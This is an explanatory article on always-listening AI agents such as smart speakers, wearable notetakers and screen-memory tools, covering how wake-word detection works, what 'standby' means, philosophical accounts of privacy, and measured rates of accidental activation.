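# Always-listening AI agents and the line between standby and action

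## How devices listen and watch before anyone calls on them

An always-listening AI agent is a program that takes in sound or screen content continuously, or at short intervals, whether or not its user has asked for anything. "Agent" here means software that can do things, such as look up the weather, draft an email or switch on a lamp, as well as answer questions. Smart speakers such as Amazon's Echo made this arrangement familiar. An Echo keeps its microphones on but does nothing its owner would notice until somebody says "Alexa". The phrase a device listens for in this way is its wake word. An invocation is any event that counts as calling on the agent, such as a spoken wake word, a button press or a schedule the user set. Standby is the state before an invocation, when the agent is already taking in sound or screen content.

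For a long time, a speaker in standby did little more than check the last few moments of sound for one phrase and discard them. Newer products can do much more, such as a watch that summarises its wearer's conversations through the day, or a desktop tool that periodically captures the screen and writes notes on what was there. Whether such a product is still waiting, and when it has begun to act, depends on what its parts do and in what order.

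### From the microphone to an answer

A device samples the continuous signal from its microphone thousands of times a second. Apple gives a rate of 16,000 samples a second in an early technical account of the "Hey Siri" detector. Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements*, a specification for manufacturers who build Alexa into their own products, sets the same rate.

The samples go into a ring buffer, a short, fixed-length memory in which new audio continuously overwrites the oldest. In Amazon's specification, one program writes to the buffer and at least two others can read from it. One of these searches for the wake word, and another sends audio onward if the search succeeds. They read samples by number, and a program that reads too late gets newer sound because the older sound has been overwritten. In Echo speakers the buffer sits in temporary memory, and according to Amazon's *Alexa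 Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018), the device writes no audio to storage. Google similarly says that a device with its Assistant in standby processes snippets of a few seconds and neither sends nor saves them unless it detects an activation.

Searching the buffer all day takes power. According to Apple, hands-free Siri on the iPhone 6 worked only while the phone was charging. From the 6S onward, a small auxiliary chip called the Always On Processor did the continuous listening, so the main processor did not have to run. The Apple Watch has a much smaller battery, so early versions ran the detector only after a motion sensor registered a raised wrist. Some hardware first runs an even simpler test that only separates speech from silence.

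The wake-word detector is a small neural network, and it does not recognise words in general. In Apple's early version, software cut the sound into slices of about a hundredth of a second and described each slice by its spectrum, meaning how much energy it held at each frequency. The network took about twenty slices at a time, or 0.2 seconds of sound. For each such window it gave a probability to each of some twenty classes: the successive sounds of "Hey Siri", silence, and one class for all other speech. A further calculation then checked whether the right sounds had come in the right order. For every position i in the phrase and every moment t, it kept a running score:

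F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) } + q(i, t)

Here q(i, t) is the network's log score for the i-th sound at time t, s(i) is a penalty for staying on the same sound, and m(i−1) is a penalty for moving on from the previous one. The formula takes the better score from staying or moving, then adds q(i, t). A drawn-out "Heeey Siri" and a clipped one can therefore both reach a high total, while the same sounds in the wrong order will not. If the score at the last position passes a threshold, Siri wakes. If it falls a little short, the phone becomes more sensitive for a few seconds in case the speaker tries again.

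On an iPhone, sound that passes this check wakes only the main processor, which runs a larger network on the same sound. In the first phones with the auxiliary chip, the small network had five layers of 32 units and the large one had five layers of 192, giving it 36 times as many connections between one layer and the next. *Multi-Task Learning for Voice Trigger Detection*, by Sigtia, Clark and colleagues, describes the same two-stage design for smart speakers. The small model can be lax because it is meant to miss as few real requests as possible and leave the doubtful cases to the larger one.

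By the time of iOS 17, Apple had added more checks. A phone compares the voice with samples its owner recorded during set-up. It then examines the whole utterance, including the words after the trigger phrase, and estimates whether the speaker was addressing Siri. One test looks at how many rival transcriptions the speech recogniser produces, because background chatter tends to produce more of them than a clear request does. Another checks the text for sentences that mention Siri without addressing it. Both tests rely on the speech recogniser's output, so a phone may transcribe a stray remark, on the device, before rejecting it as not meant for Siri.

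Amazon puts its second check on a server. When an Echo's detector fires, the device turns on a blue light, opens a connection and starts streaming. The stream begins with a little sound from before the wake word, which helps the server gauge background noise. The specification for other manufacturers sets this at half a second. The device then sends the wake word and everything the microphone picks up until the server sends an instruction to stop. The server tests the wake word again with more computing power than the speaker has, and drops the audio if the test fails. This catches words such as "election" and "Alexis", as well as the "Alexa" in an Amazon commercial. The second check is a sensible way to reduce wrong answers, but it does less for privacy because the sound has already left the house.

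After detecting the wake word, the assistant processes the request. Amazon's example is a question about the weather in Menlo Park. Speech recognition turns the audio into several candidate sentences, some of them nonsense ("watt is the whether"), and scores each one. A language-understanding program takes the best candidate and extracts an intent, Weather, and a place. A separate program, which Amazon calls a skill, fetches the forecast, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. Newer assistants use a large language model for much of the middle of this process. The model interprets the request and can use tools such as a calendar, an email account or a web search. Some models take the audio directly and need no transcript. With a language model and tools, a wake-word error could have wider consequences than an unwanted weather report.

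### From the screen to a memory

Screen capture has no equivalent of the wake word. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, for example, is an opt-in feature for Codex, the company's coding agent, on Mac computers. Once the user has granted permission to record the screen, Chronicle saves captures to a temporary folder, where they stay for hours at most while Chronicle is running. Periodically, it starts a short-lived background session of Codex, which may receive selected screenshots, text extracted from them by recognition software, the times, and the paths of files on the computer. This step takes place on OpenAI's servers. Chronicle stores the resulting summary on the user's own machine as a text file called a "memory". When the user later gives Codex a task, relevant memories may be included, so the user has less to explain.

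With an Echo, the request comes near the start of the process, before transcription. Chronicle finishes reading and summarising before any request is made, and there may never be one. A user who never mentions Tuesday's spreadsheet to Codex may still have a note about it on disk.

### Three families of product

Wake-word speakers do the least before a request. They hold a few seconds of sound and test it for a phrase. Some devices now test for more. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* explains that owners can set some Echo models to detect smoke alarms or breaking glass. Google's *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve* mentions home devices with cameras that can treat a gesture, a gaze or lip movement as an activation. These devices still test against a fixed list of patterns, and a match starts something the owner chose in advance.

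Ambient notetakers go further and work out what people are saying as they say it. They rely on ambient capture, the continuous or periodic intake of surrounding speech or screen content without a request for each item. Amazon's Bee is a wearable with a single button that starts and stops capture. Amazon says that Bee processes conversations in real time and stores no audio. It does produce transcripts and summaries, and with access to email and a calendar it can draft a message that its wearer mentioned needing to send. Siri Recap, on the Apple Watch, summarises conversations whenever the wearer has switched it on or on a schedule the wearer has set. Cox (2026), in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, describes chatting with a barista and, about ten minutes later, finding a summary on his watch and phone that he had not specifically requested. It is debatable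 whether switching the feature on amounts to a request for everything that follows.

Screen-memory tools such as Chronicle capture what appears on the display, much as notetakers capture speech. Chronicle has no access to the microphone or to the computer's own sound, so it captures only the parts of a meeting that appear on the screen.

A device can belong to more than one family. The Apple Watch that runs Siri Recap also has Live Rewind, which shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text when the wearer double-presses the crown. Apple says Live Rewind transcribes nothing in the background until then. In that respect it resembles a speaker with a button in place of a wake word.

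In late 2026, wake-word speakers are a mature product, customers already have Amazon's Bee, and OpenAI has released Chronicle as a research preview. Apple has been testing Siri Recap in the watchOS 27.3 beta on its Series 12 and Ultra 4 watches, according to MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026). OpenAI's own speaker is so far known only through reporting. *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) relays a Bloomberg story in which unnamed sources described a portable, screenless device with a camera, intended to anticipate its owner's needs. According to that story, OpenAI aimed to unveil the device in 2026 and release it in 2027.

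### How much there is to store

Speech takes far more storage as sound than as text. At 16,000 samples a second and 2 bytes a sample, sound takes 32 kilobytes (kB) a second, or about 115 megabytes an hour. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played television shows to smart speakers and counted 1.057 million words in 134 hours, or about 7,900 words an hour. At six bytes a word (five letters and a space), an hour of that speech takes about 47 kB as text.

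| Stretch of talk | Raw audio | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 480 kB | 0.2 kB |
| 1 hour | 115 MB | 47 kB |
| 16-hour day | 1.8 GB | 760 kB |
| 1 year of such days | 670 GB | 280 MB |

These are rough figures. The yearly transcript is probably too large, since few people are surrounded by television dialogue for sixteen hours a day. An hour of audio compressed to 16 kilobits a second, a plausible rate for speech, takes about 7 MB. That is still about 150 times the size of the transcript, compared with about 2,400 times without compression.

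A year of raw audio would fill much of a laptop's disk, while a year of transcripts would take up only a small part of a phone's storage. A maker that deletes the audio and keeps the transcripts discards more than 99.9% of the data, including the tone of voice, but keeps nearly all the words. It can therefore truthfully say that "no audio is stored" while the device keeps a searchable record of its wearer's day.

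Storage does little to limit what a notetaker or screen-memory tool keeps, but computing power limits it more, at least for now. OpenAI warns that Chronicle's background sessions use up a subscriber's allowance quickly, and Apple sets daily limits on features that rely on its servers, such as Siri Recap. Those limits reflect the current cost of running models and will probably loosen as that cost falls.

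### Eight stages

The steps in these chains reduce to eight, and a product's standby can include any of them.

1. Sense: turn sound or screen content into data.
2. Hold: keep the raw data briefly, in a ring buffer or a temporary folder.
3. Classify: test the data against a fixed set of patterns, such as a wake word or a siren.
4. Interpret: work out the content, by transcribing speech, reading text in an image or writing a summary.
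5. Keep: store something after the temporary copy has gone. Usually this is derived data, meaning transcripts, summaries, labels or profiles made from the captured audio or images.
6. Send: pass data to another machine, such as the maker's server.
7. Prepare: get something ready that nobody has asked for, such as a draft reply.
8. Intervene: do something that reaches the user or the outside world, from a notification to a sent message.

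The stages are numbered roughly from the least a device can do to the most, but real products do not always follow that order. An Echo sends audio before interpreting it. Siri Recap interprets first, on the wearer's iPhone, then sends a condensed text to Apple's servers for the final summary. The watch's Sound Recognition feature goes straight from classifying to intervening. When it detects a siren, it alerts the wearer without making a transcript. Few people would object to that, even though the feature reaches the eighth stage without a request. A notetaker that never gets past the fifth stage, however, may hold months of other people's conversations.

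## What standby means, and whether a machine's hearing counts

Whether a siren detector or a notetaker counts as idle depends on what "standby" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

An agent is in standby under the trigger definition as long as nothing has called on it. It is in standby under the data-flow definition as long as nothing it takes in leaves the device or is kept beyond the buffer, and under the effect definition as long as it changes nothing outside itself.

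Makers of smart speakers tend to use the trigger definition and add a promise about data. Google says that its Assistant waits in standby until it detects an activation and sends nothing before then. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, also distinguishes an active assistant from one in standby waiting for its wake-up word. According to Lexgo's *New EDPB guidelines on virtual voice assistants*, the Board wants it to be obvious which state the assistant is in. A light can show this on a speaker, but it is less clear what a light should show on a device that does most of its work before anyone asks for anything.

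### Four cases

A smart speaker that is testing sound for its wake word is in standby on all three definitions. Standby ends on all three when the detector fires, because the device almost immediately registers a call, opens a stream to a server and turns on a light. Google notes, however, that a recording may include a few seconds from before the activation, so some words spoken during standby can reach its servers. Google also treats standby as over when a noise merely sounds like "Hey Google", so a detection by the device ends standby whether or not anybody called. Requiring somebody to actually say the phrase would be odder, because a speaker could then stream a family argument to a server by mistake and still count as being in standby.

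A watch that summarises conversations all day on a schedule is harder to classify. Under the trigger definition, the answer depends on whether setting a schedule counts as calling on the agent. If it does, the watch is active whenever the schedule is running. Someone who expects a new request each time would say it has been on standby for weeks. Under the data-flow definition, the watch is clearly active, since Siri Recap sends condensed text to Apple's servers and keeps a summary. Under the effect definition, it is mostly on standby. Apple says the watch notifies its wearer when a scheduled session starts or stops, but nothing else noticeable happens until a summary appears.

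The results are nearly reversed for the siren detector. Nobody has called on it, and Apple says the watch and the iPhone do all the processing. So when it alerts a deaf wearer to a fire engine, it is still in standby under the trigger and data-flow definitions and has acted only under the effect definition.

The last case is an agent that overhears its user promise a colleague some figures, drafts the email, and leaves it unsent. The user asked the agent for nothing, so under the trigger definition it is still in standby. Under the data-flow definition, it left standby when it saved the draft. Under the effect definition, the answer depends on whether an unsent draft counts as a change in the world. If it does, almost any agent that stores anything has left standby, and the effect definition adds little to the data-flow one. If it doesn't, an agent could write any number of unsent drafts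 and still be in standby.

| Case | Trigger definition | Data-flow definition | Effect definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker testing sound for its wake word | Standby | Standby | Standby |
| Watch summarising all day on a schedule | Depends on whether a schedule is a call | Not standby | Standby until a notice or summary appears |
| Detector that reports a siren | Standby | Standby | Not standby once it alerts the wearer |
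| Agent that drafts an email unasked and does not send it | Standby | Not standby | Standby, if an unsent draft changes nothing |

The definitions agree only on the oldest and simplest product, and a setting on Google's devices can make them disagree even there. If an owner turns on "Improve how Assistant activates on your devices", which is off by default, the device may store recordings of what Google calls near activations, meaning sounds that almost woke the Assistant. It can store up to 20 of these a day and keep them for up to 63 days, so it may hold as many as 1,260 clips at a time, and it gives no sign that it is recording. Under the trigger definition the device never leaves standby, while under the data-flow definition it leaves standby up to 20 times a day. The clips stay on the device, which uses them to adjust its detector and then sends Google a summary of the adjustments, a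 method called federated learning. A data-flow definition therefore also has to specify whether sending something computed from the sound counts as sending the sound.

The data-flow definition also has to specify how long a buffer can be. "Nothing outlives the buffer" meaningfully restricts a speaker with a few seconds of memory, but OpenAI's Chronicle can keep its screen captures in a temporary folder for hours. If that folder counts as a buffer, a whole morning's work could sit on the disk during standby. The definition also doesn't limit how a device can immediately respond to what it hears. A lock that bolted the front door whenever it heard shouting, and stored nothing, would satisfy it.

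The three definitions address different concerns. A person who asks whether an agent is in standby may want to know whether the owner asked for what it is doing, who could learn what was said, or whether anything might go wrong while no one is paying attention. Because one word can't answer all of these questions, it seems most useful to keep "standby" for the state before a call, as Google does, and to define separately the agent's standby scope, meaning what it may sense, hold, infer, keep, send or do in that state. A speaker that holds a few seconds of sound and a notetaker that keeps a year of transcripts can both be in standby, with different scopes.

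### The case that idle listening is harmless

Some people think that most of this matters very little, as long as no human being is listening. Their argument runs as follows.

1. A person loses privacy only when another person gains access to something private.
2. In standby, only software processes the sound.
3. So standby costs no privacy.

Richard Posner, then a judge on a US federal appeals court, made a version of this argument about government surveillance in a newspaper article, *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (Posner, 2005). He defended the National Security Agency (NSA) and other Pentagon bodies that had been gathering Americans' communications on a large scale, writing that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". There was so much data that computers had to search it first for names, addresses and phone numbers that might be of interest. He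 pointed out that a computer is not sentient, and that its sifting keeps people from reading most private data. On this view the machine protects privacy, because without it officers would have to read more.

Posner accepted that officers would read whatever the computers picked out. He thought the only valid reason to forbid this was the fear that officials would use the material to blackmail or intimidate the administration's opponents, which he considered unlikely in a government that leaked so much. A reply on the TeachPrivacy blog the same day called his argument "quite startling and troublesome" because the surveillance he wanted would cover people who weren't suspected of anything.

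The argument fits a wake-word detector better than it fits the NSA. The detector rejects nearly all the audio it tests, the buffer overwrites the rejected audio, and no officer is waiting to review what the detector accepts.

A philosophical defence of the first premise came after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much internet and phone data the NSA and its British counterpart were collecting. *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (Macnish, 2018) compares two accounts of privacy. On the control account, people lose privacy when they lose control over their information. On the access account, they lose it only when someone accesses that information. On a further account, contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information moves in keeping with the norms of the setting it came from. Macnish argued that the two sides in the Snowden affair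 were talking past each other, because the agencies thought in terms of access and saw no violation in data that nobody read, while their critics thought in terms of control and saw a vast one.

Macnish took the access side. In his main example, he leaves his diary in a coffee shop and comes back half an hour later to find it on the table of a stranger, who says she kept it safe and did not open it. He argues that he has lost no privacy, even though the diary was out of his control. He extends this to governments, arguing that they have not violated his privacy if they collect his data but never access it.

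In another of his examples, which is closer to a microphone in the home, a spy points a laser microphone at a house to pick up a couple's conversation through the closed windows. The couple suspect this and play music through speakers facing the glass, so the spy hears nothing. Macnish says the spy has wronged them, not least by trying to listen, but has not violated the privacy of what they said.

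### Losing control without being heard

The philosopher Julie Inness, whom Macnish treats as the most thorough defender of the control account, would reject the first premise. In one of her cases, a woman thinks a third party is trying to overhear her conversation and drags her friend into a closet to finish it. On the access account, the eavesdropper has only threatened their privacy. Inness disagrees, because the friends had to hide in a place that should have been under their control. Macnish replies with the example of a crowded party. If he noticed someone loitering within earshot and suggested to his friend that they talk another day, he would say that their conversation had been threatened but not invaded.

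The domestic equivalent is a couple who go into the garden to talk because there is a speaker in the kitchen. If the speaker was only checking for its wake word, the access account implies that the couple lost only some comfort, whereas the control account implies that they had lost some privacy before they went outside. People's intuitions differ, and it is hard to see what further fact about the speaker would settle the matter.

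The dispute between the control and access accounts may not need settling. Some defenders of the control account have revised it so that privacy depends on whether information flows to others and, if it does, whether the person it concerns is the right kind of source of that flow. On this version the unopened diary involves no loss of privacy, because no information has flowed. Asgarinia concludes that this source-control account and the actual-access account give the same verdicts in every case, and that neither is preferable. If so, people's loss of control over the sound in their kitchen does not by itself defeat the first premise.

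Macnish is explicit that, on the access account, someone can be harmed without losing any privacy. In another version of the diary story, the stranger has not read a page, but she sees the owner's alarm, realises that he is a public figure, and pretends that she has read it. She demands £100,000 to keep quiet. He has lost no privacy, but he is worse off than if she had read the diary out of curiosity and never mentioned it. Macnish concludes that seizing control of someone's information can do more harm than violating their privacy.

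He explains part of that harm through risk, using a scheme from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. For any gamble, Wolff asks who stands to lose, who stands to gain and who decides. While the diary is in its owner's pocket, the owner fills all three roles. Once a stranger holds it, the owner still stands to lose, but the stranger decides and stands to gain. Wolff sees the same arrangement in the banks that took large risks with other people's money before the crash of 2007–08.

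Smart speakers also separate the people at risk from the one who decides. The household is harmed if something leaks, but the maker determines what the detector searches for and can change it with an update. The maker also benefits from the data. Google says that saved Assistant activity, including unintended activations, helps it develop its services. When someone wears a notetaker around guests, the wearer decides and benefits. A speaker's ring buffer exposes a few seconds of talk at any moment, plus whatever a future update might allow, while a notetaker can expose months of conversation. So even on the access account, the defence of idle listening is much stronger for the speaker than for the notetaker.

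### Software that acts on what it hears

The second premise, that only software processes the sound, holds for a speaker that has never woken, but after an activation people can be involved too. Google says that human reviewers, some of them working for other companies, read the text of Assistant queries after it has separated the queries from users' accounts. If the owner has Web & App Activity turned on, Google stores unintended activations and treats them like any others. A reviewer can therefore end up reading a remark that the device mistook for a request.

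A notetaker is designed to produce summaries for its wearer to read, and these include what other people said. When it works as intended, the wearer took part in those conversations and already had access to them. But if it summarises a conversation at the next table, the wearer learns something new, which is a loss of privacy on both Macnish's and Inness's accounts.

A more basic objection is that software can affect someone's life without any person learning anything. In an example from Eldon Soifer and David Elliott (2014), retold in emptysqua.re's *What does privacy mean now*, a person in the shower notices something watching through the window. It matters a great deal whether it is the neighbour or the neighbour's cat. People care about being seen partly because other people's opinions affect their careers and lives, while the cat's opinion affects nothing. The post likens advertising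 networks to the cat, describing them as mildly creepy but unimportant.

A wake-word detector does look a lot like the cat, since it has one response to one phrase. An agent that interprets what it hears and can use a calendar and an email account is different, because what it hears can change what happens next. Suppose a home device inferred from a cough that someone was ill, and an insurer's software raised their premium. No human would have learned of the cough, but the person would have good reason to object. Some philosophers of privacy therefore hold that what matters is what the listener is able and empowered to do with the information, not whether it is conscious. Others argue that when an organisation relies on software to do its work, the software's access is the organisation's access, much as the law can attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer. The Nation's *Computer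 Programs Are People, Too* considers the further step of treating smart programs as persons in law, which would change privacy as a result.

Posner could answer that the insurer's surcharge is the wrong, and that the law should deal with the surcharge, not the listening. This is a good answer for the siren detector, because its possible responses are few and known in advance, so an owner can judge each one. The answer works less well for an agent with open-ended abilities, because nobody can list beforehand what it might do with a remark. Posner's example also dates from a time when software did less, and the computers in it searched for names and phone numbers. Software that can summarize an argument between two people does much of what his intelligence officer was there to do.

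### The suspicion of being heard

Even if both premises hold, and the sound in the kitchen never reaches a person or affects anything, people may behave differently because they think it might. Macnish takes this point from Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison design in which a warder in a central tower can see and hear into every cell but the prisoners cannot see the warder. Bentham expected the prisoners to act as if the warder was always watching. Macnish finds the same effect in East Germany, where the secret police could influence people who believed that their privacy was, or might be, compromised. He calls it prudent for people to act as if someone has accessed their information when they cannot know whether anyone has.

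Talking devices may strengthen the effect. *People Can Be So Fake* (Calo, 2010), a review of research on how people respond to machines, reports that people react more strongly to an interface the more human qualities it has, such as language, a voice or a face, and that even the slightest sign of intention can be enough to trigger a reaction. A speaker with a first name and a pleasant voice could therefore make a room feel occupied, regardless of what the device's buffer holds.

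Apple's watch features are a useful test because Apple took care to limit what anyone can access. In Tsai's *Audio Intelligence* (2026), a blog post that collects reactions to the features, Wiley Hodges praises Apple for making them opt-in and for ruling out audio recordings and detailed transcripts. But he is uneasy and expects wearers to face a new suspicion that their watches are recording every word. One commenter on the post foresees refusing to talk to people until they turn their watches off. Rijo (2026) points out in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* that Siri Recap gives people nearby no cue that it is on, which probably adds to the distrust. The technology writer John Gruber takes the opposite view in Tsai's collection. He considers devices that capture speech inevitable and would rather Apple set a cautious example before others sell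 all-day recorders.

These are the opinions of a few people who follow technology closely, not measurements. Some early research on chatbots suggests that people may tell a machine more than they would tell another person. The objection from behaviour is probably the least well supported of the three for ordinary households, although the history behind it is serious. One could also reply that a mistaken fear calls for better information and no change to the device, but that works only if people can find out that the fear is mistaken. A household that has to take the maker's word is in much the same position as Macnish in the coffee shop, looking at a closed diary on someone else's table.

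### When data counts as "collected"

For more than thirty years, the US Defense Department had an official rule much like the access account. Its intelligence branches could collect information about Americans only for certain purposes. Under *DoD 5240.1-R* (1982), information counted as collected only once an employee had received it for use in official duties. If a source volunteered information, it was collected when an employee officially accepted it. Data acquired electronically also had to be in intelligible form before it counted. An intelligence handbook quoted by The Intercept (2014) summed up the rule as "gathering, plus", meaning that after the agency gathered the information, an employee had to do something that showed an intention to use or keep it.

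The time limit for keeping information about Americans started when an agency received it for use. C4ISRNET's *4 major changes coming to DoD intel policy* (2016) reported that agencies could therefore hold data indefinitely if nobody analysed it. By the same logic, a smart speaker could upload every word spoken in a house for years, and its maker would have collected nothing until an employee listened to the recordings.

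In 2016 the Department of Defense replaced the rule. According to its fact sheet (2016), collection now occurs "upon receipt". The new manual makes an exception for information that "only momentarily passes through a computer system". Privacy advocates told Defense One (2016) that the clock still started too late.

The new rule is close to the data-flow definition of standby. It counts stored data whether or not anyone reads it, with an exception for data that leaves only a passing trace. A ring buffer that overwrites itself every few seconds would easily fit the exception, but Google's near activations, which can stay on a device for up to 63 days, would not. The analogy is limited because the manual sets out when intelligence agencies' duties begin and is not meant to define privacy. Still, the department's decision to give up the access test for this purpose is significant, since it had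 every reason to prefer that test.

The old rule applied only once data became intelligible, so it gave more weight to a transcript than to the raw signal behind it. Makers of newer devices who stress that they store no audio give more weight to the signal. Apple carefully says that audio "flows" into a protected buffer on its watch, which then processes and deletes it. In *New Apple Watches have ears*, the blogger Dr. Drang (2026) mocked the verb and asked whether making a transcript is not itself a kind of saving. Under the Pentagon's 2016 wording, the sound behind a Siri Recap summary would probably count as momentary, but the summary, which the wearer can keep, would not.

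## What counts as calling on the agent

Standby ends when the agent is invoked, so a maker can lengthen or shorten standby by choosing which events count as an invocation. The clearest is a button press. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) note that pressing a device can wake its assistant, but that almost every voice assistant on the market relies on a spoken phrase. Some devices also keep listening for a few seconds after an answer, so a follow-up question needs no wake word. Others try to infer from a person's voice or position whether a remark is meant for them. Siri Recap can start on a schedule.

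People can invoke an assistant without meaning to. The EDPB uses the term "accidental users" for people who unknowingly make requests of one. Some say something that the device mistakes for its wake word, which is a misactivation. Others say the real wake word without knowing that a device is listening for it, as a visitor might if the owner had changed the phrase. The detector has then worked correctly, even though the speaker didn't mean to call the assistant. The Board thinks an accidental activation is highly unlikely to amount to valid consent.

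### Why fewer missed calls mean more false ones

The maker of a wake-word detector chooses the threshold that a score must pass to wake the device. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, found the thresholds for a first-generation Echo by gaining full access to its software. On a scale from 0 to 1, any score above 0.57 woke the device. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counted as a "near miss", which turned on no light and sent no audio. The threshold fell to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or handling a call, presumably because the wake word is harder to pick out then. The lower threshold also made the Echo easier to wake by mistake.

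For a threshold τ, the two kinds of error are:

missed calls = P(score < τ | somebody called)

false wakes = P(score ≥ τ | nobody called)

Lowering the detection threshold τ reduces missed calls but causes more false wakes, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both, a maker needs a detector whose scores separate calls from other sounds more cleanly.

The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (Kim, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a ratio, C, of the harm of a false wake to the harm of a missed call. If the score p were a true probability that somebody was calling, waking would be worthwhile when p times the harm of a missed call exceeded (1 − p) times the harm of a false wake, or p > C/(1 + C). Someone who considers a false wake four times as bad as a missed call should then set the threshold at 0.8, and someone who considers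 it a quarter as bad should set it at 0.2. Real scores are rarely true probabilities, and Kim and colleagues choose their threshold by trial on test data, but the formula shows that choosing a threshold means judging whose inconvenience matters. The maker usually makes that judgement for the household, although Google has let owners adjust the sensitivity of its wake word since 2020.

According to the EDPB, developers who run a second check on a server tend to set the first threshold fairly low, so they accept some unwanted uploads by design.

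False wakes would be a problem even with a very accurate detector, because real calls are so rare. If a detector made one independent decision a second and wrongly woke once in every 50,000 decisions, it would wake by mistake nearly twice over the 86,400 seconds in a day.

Newer software faces the same trade-off. In *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026), Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav of Samsung tested a language model that reviews each activation after transcription and blocks it if the model's confidence that the activation was accidental reaches a set threshold. A higher threshold therefore blocks fewer activations. The genuine requests in the table are 100 that the researchers' annotators marked as free of noise and other problems.

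| Confidence needed to block | Genuine requests blocked | Accidental activations let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 6% | 45% |
| 0.90 | 3% | 75% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 97% |

With background noise, unclear pronunciation or cut-off audio, the model blocked 21% of genuine requests at 0.85 and 11% at 0.90. The researchers then added a memory of how users had reacted to past errors, for instance by saying "stop" after an unwanted answer. At 0.90, this reduced the accidental activations let through from 75% to 59% and the genuine but noisy requests blocked from 11% to 7%. At 0.85, the model with memory blocked far fewer genuine requests but let through more accidental activations. Some of the test cases had also supplied examples for the memory, so these gains are probably slightly overstated.

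The accidental activations in this test were difficult cases because each had already passed a wake-word detector and produced a plausible sentence. They made up 1,309 of the 3,667 interactions, but that share reflects how the researchers assembled the data, not how often activations are accidental.

### How often speakers wake by mistake

The best starting point for a rate is still the 2020 experiment by Dubois and colleagues, which was also the source of the television dialogue count used in the storage estimates above. They tested seven speakers running four assistants: a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod, a Harman Kardon Invoke with Microsoft's Cortana, and four Amazon Echo Dots, two from each of two generations. The Echo Dots could use any of four wake words ("Alexa", "Amazon", "Echo" or "Computer"), so the researchers ran extra rounds to test them all. They put the speakers in a sound-insulated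 cabinet and played them 217 episodes of 12 Netflix shows, 134 hours in total. They did this twice in Boston and twice in London, for a total of 536 hours. They tested the Invoke only in Boston, because Harman Kardon did not sell it in Britain.

The researchers looked for activations in three ways. They used a camera to detect the light that each speaker turns on when it wakes. They checked the activation logs that Amazon and Google provide to account holders. They also monitored network traffic, which was harder to interpret because the speakers encrypt it. For each device they recorded a week of idle traffic, then asked at least 135 short questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" They set a threshold halfway between the highest idle peak and the lowest peak during a question. For the Home Mini these peaks were 41.7 and 50.5 kilobytes a second, so anything above 46.1 counted as an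 activation.

The three signals mostly agreed. For Amazon's and Google's speakers, the camera and the logs both caught between 96.4% and 99.3% of misactivations. The camera and the traffic agreed on every misactivation of the Home Mini, on 97.6% and 94.6% for the two generations of Echo Dot, and on 81% for the Invoke. The traffic test did not work for the HomePod because its idle traffic sometimes peaked at 146 kilobytes a second, far above the 6.9 that a question could produce. In four cases a light came on but no entry appeared in the log, and in three of these the traffic suggested that audio had left the device. The researchers considered this too rare to suggest a significant risk of hidden recording. They had no access to the devices' internal state, so the camera, their main method, would have missed a speaker that woke without an outward sign.

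Dubois and colleagues discarded any activation within 20 seconds of the exact wake word appearing in the subtitles, and counted the rest as misactivations. In Boston, the Invoke had 54, the second-generation Echo Dot set to "Echo" had 53, and the HomePod had 51, or about 0.4 each per hour of television.

The study's best-known figures are higher, at up to 0.95 misactivations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. Both come from the second-generation Echo Dot set to "Echo" while *Riverdale* was playing. The *Riverdale* episodes contained about 70,000 words, so the rate is based on roughly ten activations. The researchers' project page attributes the 0.95 to the Home Mini during *The West Wing*, which does not match the table in the paper. That table gives the worst show for each combination of speaker and wake word. The last column below applies each rate to a home where a speaker hears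 20,000 words a day.

| Speaker and wake word | Highest rate per hour | Highest rate per 10,000 words | Per day at 20,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo Dot 2, "Echo" | 0.95 | 1.43 (*Riverdale*) | 2.9 |
| Echo Dot 2, "Amazon" | 0.56 | 1.20 (*Narcos*) | 2.4 |
| Invoke, "Cortana" | 0.93 | 1.04 (*The West Wing*) | 2.1 |
| HomePod, "Hey Siri" | 0.58 | 1.00 (*Narcos*) | 2.0 |
| Echo Dot 3, "Computer" | 0.58 | 0.94 (*Greenleaf*) | 1.9 |
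| Echo Dot 2, "Computer" | 0.64 | 0.80 (*Narcos*) | 1.6 |
| Home Mini, "OK/Hey Google" | 0.60 | 0.73 (*The Big Bang Theory*) | 1.5 |
| Echo Dot 3, "Echo" | 0.56 | 0.63 (*The West Wing*) | 1.3 |
| Echo Dot 3, "Amazon" | 0.38 | 0.57 (*Riverdale*) | 1.1 |
| Echo Dot 2, "Alexa" | 0.38 | 0.34 (*Jane the Virgin*) | 0.7 |
| Echo Dot 3, "Alexa" | 0.18 | 0.27 (*The L Word*) | 0.5 |

A household with the worst combination could therefore expect about three misactivations a day, but that is a high estimate. Across all twelve shows, the same speaker had 53 misactivations in 1.057 million words, or 0.5 per 10,000, which is one a day. Even that is probably too high, because the researchers combined both rounds and counted each distinct misactivation once. If most of them occurred in only one round, a household that heard the dialogue once would get little more than half as many. The rate at home could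 also be higher, because the speakers activated more often on unclear speech, and a family talking over dinner may be harder to understand than actors. Most of these devices seem likely to misactivate between once every few days and twice a day.

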